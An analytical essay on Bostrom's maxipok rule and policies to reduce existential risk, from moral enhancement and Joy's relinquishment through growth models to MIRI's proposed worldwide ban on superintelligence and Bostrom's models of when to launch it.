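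Secrecy would also appeal to someone who cared only about reducing risk, since fanatics couldn't avoid a treatment they had never heard of. But people can't report the side effects of a drug they don't know they are taking. If a government had secretly given its citizens oxytocin because of the early experiments, and the drug had made them less cooperative towards other ethnic groups, years might have passed before anyone looked for the cause. Officials who could secretly give a population one drug could also give it others.

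Even an open programme would affect people's ability to object. Citizens of a strong world government, or people wearing the Panopticon's tags, can obey a regime they believe is unjust, and they will still want to change it if it weakens. A treatment that alters people's motives may also alter their opinion of the treatment. If 90% approved of it afterwards, we couldn't tell whether they had learned something or the drug had produced their approval. They might not know why they behaved well either. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people under the machine seem unable to justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grave wrongs, presumably because they couldn't know whether they had refrained or the machine had stopped them.

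Upbringing also shapes our motives without our consent, as Persson and Savulescu could fairly reply, but children meet parents, teachers, books and friends who disagree with one another, and many children later reject what they learned. Giving everyone the same treatment would leave no untreated adults for comparison. If it slightly dulled anger at injustice, only people whose anger it had dulled would be in a position to notice. The treatment could directly damage humanity's ability to recognize value, which Bostrom wants to preserve. Doctors could stop giving the drug, but only if a treated population decided that they should.

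## Giving up dangerous technology

People who propose surveillance or moral enhancement assume that dangerous inventions will keep arriving. Humanity could instead decide not to make them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for this in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

### What Joy asked for

Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a self-replicating machine could also copy itself and spread across the world after a single laboratory accident.

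Joy considered two other ways out, settling space quickly and building defences. Settling space would abandon most people, and we might take our problems with us. As a defence, Eric Drexler, who did much to popularize nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment," meaning limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

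His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that banned biological and chemical weapons. He recognized that the new technologies would be harder to police, because companies develop them for profit and the same research has harmless uses. Enforcement would take a system like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale," and people would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would also need a strong code of ethics and the courage to report violations.

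The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests, since the treaty has no inspectors and talks on adding inspections collapsed the year after his essay. He also doesn't say exactly which research should stop or for how long, and what maxipok implies about his proposal depends on both.

### Permanent bans and long pauses

Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilization to be able to redesign human biology, build artificial minds and send self-replicating probes to other stars. Much the same capabilities frightened Joy. Giving up all three fields forever would therefore be permanent stagnation, even if people lived contentedly until the sun made Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Maxipok rules this out, but the survival-only rule might recommend it.

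A narrower ban needn't have this result. Humanity could presumably reach maturity without releasing a self-replicating machine into the wild, since maturity requires only the ability to build one. But Joy wanted to limit knowledge as well as products, and a civilization without the knowledge might lack that ability.

A pause, however long, differs from giving up a technology permanently. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years before humanity makes good use of the universe's resources "brief." In 2003, he estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, even counting only biological ones. But he argued that safety matters far more to a utilitarian, for whom reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

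If the settled future lasts a billion years and has the same value throughout, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Even the reduction of a millionth of one percentage point that Bostrom used to illustrate the value of safety would justify a delay of ten years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figures would be higher.

The claim troubles people because it implies that an age of stagnation is acceptable as long as it ends. At a billion lives per century, ten million years would contain 10¹⁴ lives, roughly a thousand times the number of people who have ever been born. All of them would live without any benefits of the abandoned research, including cures for the diseases that killed them. People alive today also have reason to object, since they might have benefited from that research.

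Bostrom was giving an exchange rate, not recommending such a pause, and he noted that any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. Maxipok, however, compares only probabilities, so it would also accept a pause of a hundred million years to gain the same percentage point, although on the assumptions above this would give up ten percent of the future to save one percent. This is a counterexample to the rule, but a rather remote one, because nobody could plan a pause that long. A more practical problem is that both the rule and the exchange rate are easy to misapply if we forget that waiting is dangerous too.

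### The risk of standing still

A ten-million-year pause can't be worth one percentage point of safety if the pause itself adds more than one percentage point of risk. To avoid that, the risk during the pause would have to stay below about one in a billion per year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. If the real risk were close to one in 870,000, natural hazards alone would add a percentage point of risk in about 8,700 years, and humanity would almost certainly not survive the whole pause.

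State risks accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, while transition risks arise once, during the change to a new one. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Joy reports a calculation that put this transition risk at three in a million. The nuclear standoff that followed is a state risk, because each year it continues adds to the total. If the standoff and other present dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, humanity runs a three-in-a-million risk about every 26 hours.

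The 0.1% figure comes from the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which assumed this annual chance of extinction to set a discount rate. Bostrom points out that it amounts to 9.5% per century. The figure is convenient for illustration, but nobody has measured the real rate.

Suppose that staying at today's level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that a new technology would end this risk for good but has a one-off 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The chance of surviving *n* years without the technology is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 90% after about 105 years. Giving up the technology is therefore safer only for periods shorter than this. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival would be 37% without the technology and 90% with it.

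Humanity could also wait and take the step once it is safer. If the transition risk after *n* years is *q*, the chance of surviving both the wait and the step is 0.999ⁿ × (1 − *q*). A 50-year pause would have to reduce the transition risk from 10% to below about 5.4% to raise the chance of survival. A pause of more than 105 years wouldn't raise it even if the step became perfectly safe.

| Annual risk of staying put | Time until staying put is riskier than a 10% step | Longest pause worth taking to halve the 10% |
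|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 54 years |
| 0.01% | 1,054 years | 541 years |
| 1 in 870,000 (upper estimate for natural hazards alone) | about 92,000 years | about 47,000 years |

The case for a long pause thus depends heavily on how dangerous the present is. Someone who thinks present risk is almost entirely natural can accept a pause of tens of thousands of years, while someone who puts it at 1% a year should want any pause to be short and very productive.

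MacAskill makes a related argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels without good alternatives. He worries that future stagnation could similarly leave humanity at a level of technology it can't safely sustain, for example one where engineered pathogens are easy to make and defences are poor. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is.

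Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it may seem more stable, but it will crash when the fuel runs out. It does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. Both comparisons assume that there is somewhere safe to reach. Bostrom adds that the rocket's engineers can calculate the best rate to burn fuel, but nobody knows how to solve the corresponding problem for humanity.

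### Growth models

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner put this argument in mathematical form. In their first model, the hazard rate (the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time) depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through each level once. To get the total risk, they multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time spent at that level, then add up the results. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level, so it lowers total risk even though dangerous inventions arrive sooner.

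Speed makes no difference if the hazard never falls close to zero, because catastrophe is then certain. Catastrophe is also certain if progress stops, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably go wrong.

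This model gives no reason to think that the hazard will ever fall. Aschenbrenner's earlier solo paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, addressed that question by dividing the economy into a sector that produces consumption and one that produces safety. Thorstad was responding to that earlier paper when he objected that pessimists blame technology, not consumption. In the newer model, better technology directly raises the hazard, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption.

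Consumption is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people enjoy. The hazard is proportional to *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so if society kept its consumption constant and spent all its extra wealth on safety, it would become safer as technology advanced. The planner cares about both consumption and survival, and may discount the future heavily.

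While people are poor, the planner accepts every risk and the hazard rises. Once they are richer, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard falls, for the same reasons as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough. They think the evidence supports this condition.

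They illustrate the model with technology that grows at 2% a year and an annual risk of catastrophe that is now about 0.1% and rises for roughly another 25 years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is then about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip a decade of risk. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause would lower it by about 0.65 points.

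These effects are small. If a ten-year pause gave people time to make some dangerous technology safer and so raised the chance of survival by one percentage point, the pause would be worthwhile. The model also involves giving up a good deal, since the consumption that the planner gives up can include the benefits of risky processes that the planner bans. With these figures, the share of potential consumption that people enjoy eventually halves about every 58 years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds some support in models of this kind for giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

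### Where the models could fail

The main weakness is probably the assumption of a planner. In a forum discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that even rich states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. If so, prosperity needn't make the world safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise allows that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard from falling.

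The argument also concerns progress in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the result can reverse if some technologies speed up and the things that make us safe don't. In their example, safety improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of other technology. Humanity can survive if dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but an acceleration makes catastrophe certain. A pause would help there by letting safety catch up. Someone who thinks that institutions and moral understanding improve at their own pace has good reason to think we live in such a world.

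A reader in another thread, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if the risks ahead were high enough. That can be true for a time. In the simulation, humanity faces a 35% total chance of catastrophe if it keeps growing, and stagnation, at a risk of 0.1% a year, would take about 430 years to reach the same total. The model should therefore persuade people to prefer growth on grounds of safety only if they care about the very long run, rather than mainly the next few generations, and believe that the hazard will fall.

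Developing new technology also carries transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping avoids the risk from later ones. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth adds risk. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high."

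2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. Yet according to one of the passages it quotes, the safest growth rate may be finite, because faster growth can raise transition risk. A safest rate above zero is a good argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that rate.

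### Rediscovery, holdouts and enforcement

Even a pause that would reduce risk in theory has to last long enough to work. Joy wrote that ideas "can't be put back in a box," since people can copy them freely, so he wanted humanity to act before making the dangerous discoveries. But it's hard to ban a discovery nobody has made yet without also banning much harmless research around it. If researchers elsewhere are working on similar problems, one of them will probably make the discovery anyway, as Bostrom's story about Szilard and the easy nuclear bomb suggests.

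The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead (Kurzweil 2000). This argument counts strongly against permanent relinquishment but less against a pause, which can be useful even if everyone knows that the technology will eventually arrive.

Bostrom warns that a single defector could undo the benefits of relinquishing a dangerous line of research. Suppose twenty countries can do the research, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of breaking an agreement to give it up. The chance that all of them keep the agreement for 50 years is about one in 23,000. Even if each country's yearly chance of defecting were only 0.1%, the agreement would last that long only 37% of the time. The independence assumption is too simple, because countries may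 defect in response to one another or keep the agreement because they fear the reaction, but a fifty-year pause would still need very reliable members.

Joy's history of the atomic bomb is discouraging on this point. In 1946, the United States presented the United Nations with a plan based on the idea that countries should hand their work on nuclear weapons to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A country that secretly breaks a ban may also gain more than it would in an open race, since its rivals will have stopped working on the weapon and perhaps on defences against it.

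Stronger enforcement could make defection rarer, but it brings back the dangers of surveillance and world government. Bostrom warns that people could exploit speculative fears to justify expensive and oppressive security bureaucracies, and that this could increase existential risk overall.

A global regime strong enough to enforce a pause might also make it permanent. Suppose a 20-year pause would halve the transition risk in the earlier example, raising the chance of survival from 90% to about 93%. If the pause had more than about a 3% chance of becoming permanent, a follower of maxipok would reject it. The rule therefore gives its followers strong reason to care about how a pause ends, but much less reason to care about what life is like in the meantime.

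### Choosing which technologies come first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended a milder policy called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought that preventing a feasible and profitable technology altogether was probably impossible, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well do more to prevent deadly pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

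Suppose that a new weapon will arrive in 20 years and a full defence against it in 50, and that the world faces a 1% annual risk of catastrophe while it has the weapon but not the defence.

| Policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Risk from the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 20 | Year 50 | 30 | 26% |
| Pause all research for ten years | Year 30 | Year 60 | 30 | 26% |
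| Do all research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 25 | 15 | 14% |
| Delay the weapon by ten years and bring the defence forward by ten | Year 30 | Year 40 | 10 | 10% |

The general pause achieves nothing here, and it adds ten years of exposure to the world's existing risks. Doubling the speed of research does help, as the growth models predict. Changing the order in which technologies arrive helps most. It also works if some countries refuse to take part, since a defence that one country develops can often protect others. It doesn't require a government strong enough to hold back technology forever, because even a ten-year ban can shorten the period of exposure.

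Differential development therefore also weakens the counterexample. If it can provide most of the safety that a general pause would, a follower of maxipok needn't choose an age of stagnation. The two policies would conflict only if the pause were still somewhat safer. In that case, maxipok would require the pause even if it meant giving up far more.

It is hard to know which technologies protect us. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics couldn't be divided into harmless and harmful parts, and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. This seems plausible for Drexler's swarm of machines, but much less so for better masks, air filters or broad vaccines, which would be hard to turn into weapons. Research on how a pathogen spreads lies in between, because it can help both vaccine designers and people who want to cause a pandemic.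 The choice is hardest for a technology that might cause a catastrophe but might also be the best protection against all the others, since delaying it leaves humanity exposed for longer to the catastrophes it could have prevented.

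## A worldwide ban on superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, might destroy humanity or protect it from most other dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think building it would almost certainly kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom has warned about the same danger for decades, but in 2026 he published a calculation suggesting that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence even at a high risk of death. Someone who follows maxipok has reason to disagree with both positions.

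### What enforcement would require

An online supplement to the book, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shows how much control a ban might need. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are best guesses. They would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training.

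| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the training in advance, and a new international agency may monitor or halt it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions that the agency approves, such as medical uses |

The upper limit is slightly below what companies used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

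Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where the agency would monitor it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster would struggle to reach the banned level.

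These limits would fail if better algorithms made training need much less computing power. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning, although the agency could permit some of it under supervision. The agency could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment and whereabouts. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. This monitoring would be far less extensive than Bostrom's Panopticon, and most people would hardly notice it.

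Under the harshest provisions, any party to the treaty could respond to credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes, normally after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. Even countries that had never signed could be attacked. The attackers could not annex territory, and the agency's council would review what they had done. Bostrom defended a similar use of force in 2002, against states that refused to control nanotechnology. A weakness of the draft is that the review may come after the attack, so a powerful country could destroy a rival's data centres on a pretext.

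### How long the ban would last

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity make the transition safely. Their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China stop dangerous development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances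 in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that agreement predicts catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods," which leaves open the possibility that better methods could be safe.

Whether the ban ends is crucial under maxipok, because a permanent ban would mean permanent stagnation if humanity needs superintelligence to reach technological maturity. The draft treaty includes no plan for resuming development, because MIRI thought agreeing on one would be an additional difficult step. The agency's council could loosen the limits on training by majority vote, but changing the treaty's basic purpose would need every party's consent. If 190 countries had joined and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, there would be about a 15% chance that none would object. Countries could get around this by replacing the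 treaty with a new one, but people who expect to lift a ban should probably not let a single country keep it in place.

A long ban would also become harder to enforce. Suppose training became twice as efficient every five years despite the restrictions on research. After twenty years, the agency would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to one to prevent the same AI systems. It would then be monitoring many ordinary computer owners, which would make the ban more like the Panopticon.

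### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and eventually dying of the disease.

The comparison depends on his taking a person-affecting view. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

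(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, so they are a strong argument against a permanent ban, at least for someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions. They are a much weaker argument against a temporary ban that gives people time to make superintelligence safer.

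### How long it would be worth waiting

Bostrom next lets the decision-maker choose when to launch. Waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe, because safety research continues, but some people die before they can benefit. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by a proportion *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). Expected life is longest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

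(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is immediately. The formula gives the following delays.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
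| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow rate. If safety improves quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting. At a 20% risk, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, so a cut of one percentage point justifies about six months of delay.

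The model probably overestimates the harm from short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The real rate is lower because most people aren't old yet. If we account for this and let the rate rise as today's population ages, the eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly ten years.

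Raising the paper's figure of 1,400 years to a million would shorten the best delay only from eight months to five, because the best delay already depends mainly on whether people live to see a successful launch. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader had called 1,400 years arbitrary and claimed that a million would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, however, the best delay would be about 11 years.

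Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, immediate launch is best. Risk aversion lengthens the delays, though not dramatically.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the later models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before its full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system and use it to help them. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for another year or so, and then increasingly slow.

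In many of these scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years after AGI exists. It can even be worth developing AGI sooner to reach the period of rapid safety progress. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

He also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its remaining risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. However, a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, so these tests are much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at confirming safe ones.

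The slogan makes sense only if AGI is fairly safe in the harbor. In the models, the catastrophe happens at launch, and the years before it are dangerous only if the ordinary death rate rises. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from building the system at all. MIRI would ban earlier steps because nobody knows where the point of no return is and somebody could pass it by accident. If they are right, hurrying to the harbor gives up the best chance to stop. This disagreement seems more important than the one about life expectancy.

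### What the calculation leaves out

People differ widely from the average. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that he assumes for everyone after a launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 85-year-old may not live to see a later launch. No single date is best for both, and with an early launch the young would have to accept a risk mainly for the benefit of the old.

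He sets aside most questions about who would receive the benefits. In a note, he allows that the probability of catastrophe could instead stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the simplest model, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 more years of life, since the average would be 56 years instead of 40. One reader raised a case like this, which almost everyone would find monstrous. A gamble in which everybody faces the same odds is easier to defend, but it isn't clear that superintelligence would be one.

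Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores consent. A heart patient decides for himself, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Haggstrom thinks that requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a prohibition, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches it. This seems a reasonable minimum, and Bostrom's models don't include it. A majority could still impose the risk on a minority, but a ban would likewise impose the delay on people who are dying.

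Haggstrom also thinks most people don't value their lives the way the model assumes. He expects they would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Many want their children to have children, or want the world to continue after they die. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives and friends roughly cancels out, because people love their parents as well as their grandchildren, but his argument covers only people who are already alive.

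Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which he can advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when criticized, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future.

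These replies are a good defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defence of the surgery comparison, which the paper's abstract presents as the right way to think about superintelligence. Bostrom's model counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives, but a person-affecting view could also count what those people want, including their wish that the world not end.

### Where maxipok disagrees

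Maxipok gives no weight to deaths from ageing, because they don't affect humanity's long-term potential. The only drawback of delay is the other existential risk that accumulates while people wait. If that risk is *h* per year, a successful launch would end it, and the risk from launching falls at a proportional rate of *r* per year, the chance of an OK outcome is highest if people launch when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

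Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. If natural hazards were the only other danger, the best delay would be more than 90 years. On the impersonal view, one percentage point of safety can justify a delay of millions of years, but existing people would accept a delay of only months for it.

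At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years. If superintelligence could have saved many of them, the delay would be a large sacrifice, and maxipok gives it no weight.

A little concern for posterity can move someone much closer to maxipok. One reader modelled people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20% initial risk, this extends the delay from eight months to about 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

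The views diverge more clearly over a 50-year ban. Suppose the ban reduces the risk from superintelligence by four fifths, background risk is 0.1% a year, and a ban that never ends counts as a catastrophe.

| Risk if launched now | Risk after the ban | Average years left if launched now | Average years left with the ban | Maxipok favours the ban if its chance of becoming permanent is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
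| 95% | 19% | 70 | 353 | 94% |
| 50% | 10% | 700 | 390 | 42% |
| 10% | 2% | 1,260 | 422 | 3.5% |

If Yudkowsky and Soares are roughly right about the danger, a temporary ban is better even for people alive today. At a 50% risk, maxipok favours the ban unless it is quite likely to become permanent, while Bostrom's model favours launching. The last case is the most troubling, because maxipok implies that existing people should give up two thirds of their expected years to raise the chance of an OK outcome from 90% to about 93%, provided the ban was very likely to end.

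### How a pause could go wrong

That proviso may be hard to meet. Bostrom worries that people could accept a short moratorium and then extend it indefinitely. Those in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new generation with the same reasons for delay would be in charge. Competition would normally prevent this, but a worldwide agreement removes the competition. He adds that a ban that came out of a political movement against AI would be more likely to last too long than one that officials adopted for practical reasons.

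A pause could also concentrate power. If governments exempted their militaries, AI research would move into secret programmes with less oversight, and Bostrom thinks this could make AI-assisted coups more likely. A treaty without such exemptions would avoid part of the problem, but strict enforcement could still turn totalitarian, and weak enforcement would leave the research to covert projects and uncooperative states.

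He also worries about the timing of a pause. People who paused too early, before there was much to learn from the systems, might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could build superintelligence on home computers, when nobody could control it. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by also restricting research on chips and algorithms, which shows why a safer pause tends to need more control.

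Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority, but it would be short, because it ends when a competitor catches up and he says the leaders are only months apart. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This is much closer to what he wants than an open-ended treaty, although he denies that his analysis supports any particular policy.

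Recent calls to slow AI have also asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. In July 2026, AI company employees wrote a letter calling for a slower pace, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked for "an extra year or two." Haggstrom had criticized an earlier essay by Amodei that ended "We have no time to lose." In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about pacing. A year or two is well within the range of optimal delays in Bostrom's models, but far short of the 29 years that would be best under maxipok in the example above.

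## Counting lasting curtailment as existential catastrophe

Maxipok counts against a ban on superintelligence that is too likely to become permanent, because a permanent ban is an existential catastrophe. Defenders of the rule can make the same point about several of the other cases. A policy certain to leave humanity under an inescapable tyranny, or permanently stuck at some level of technology, has no chance of an OK outcome, so maxipok would favour any alternative with even a slim chance of one.

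This is a good defence against the most frightening cases. How many other cases it covers depends on how bad and how permanent a future has to be to count as a catastrophe.

### Dystopia and stagnation

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia," in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value." An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, explains that Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. Shortform, a book-summary site, gives the example of a race for low costs and high incomes that leaves most people in bleak conditions on very low pay. Some inhabitants want an enforced dystopia, as the rulers do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most inhabitants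 want a desired dystopia, even though it lacks most of what would make the future valuable.

Bostrom's categories include many of the same cases. A dystopia with advanced technology would count as a flawed realization, and one whose rulers blocked further progress would count as permanent stagnation. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" could make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

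Ord's and Bostrom's accounts seem to differ over a world that is pleasant but never advances. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which might include such a world, though it isn't obviously a dystopia. Bostrom clearly counts it. A contented humanity that stayed on Earth for a billion years could contain 10¹⁶ lives, which is Bostrom's cautious estimate of what extinction would destroy. Strangely, maxipok still treats that future as just as much a failure as extinction this century.

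Suppose humanity could choose between this future and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of settling space. Maxipok favours the gamble, since the safe option has no chance of an OK outcome. Bostrom's larger estimates support this, because 0.1% of 10³⁴ years of life is ten trillion times the 10¹⁸ years available on Earth. But few people would take the gamble, and someone who cares mainly about those alive today would have no reason to. Widening the definition of catastrophe to include stagnation answers critics who fear that maxipok would lead to it, but creates a new counterexample for people who don't think stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction.

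### Which cases the definition excludes

| Case | Does it count as an existential catastrophe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on technologies that humanity needs to reach maturity | Yes | It is permanent stagnation |
| Tyranny that nobody can ever end and that leaves the future nearly worthless | Yes | It is a flawed realization, or stagnation if the regime also blocks technology |
| World government that costs 5% of the future | No | The loss is permanent but not drastic |
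| Pause of ten million years | No | Humanity still reaches maturity and loses about 1% of a billion-year future |
| Early lock-in of mediocre values | Unclear | It depends on whether a future worth 60% of the best one is dismal |
| Universal surveillance that people might later end | Unclear | It depends on how bad life is under it and how likely it is to end |
| Universal moral enhancement | Unclear | It might damage people's ability to notice what they have lost |

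In the first two rows, maxipok gives the verdict its critics want, provided the policy makes these outcomes likely enough to outweigh the risk it removes.

The world government and the long pause remain counterexamples because the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't cover them. Defenders could count smaller losses as drastic, which would help with the world government case but can't solve the problem in general.

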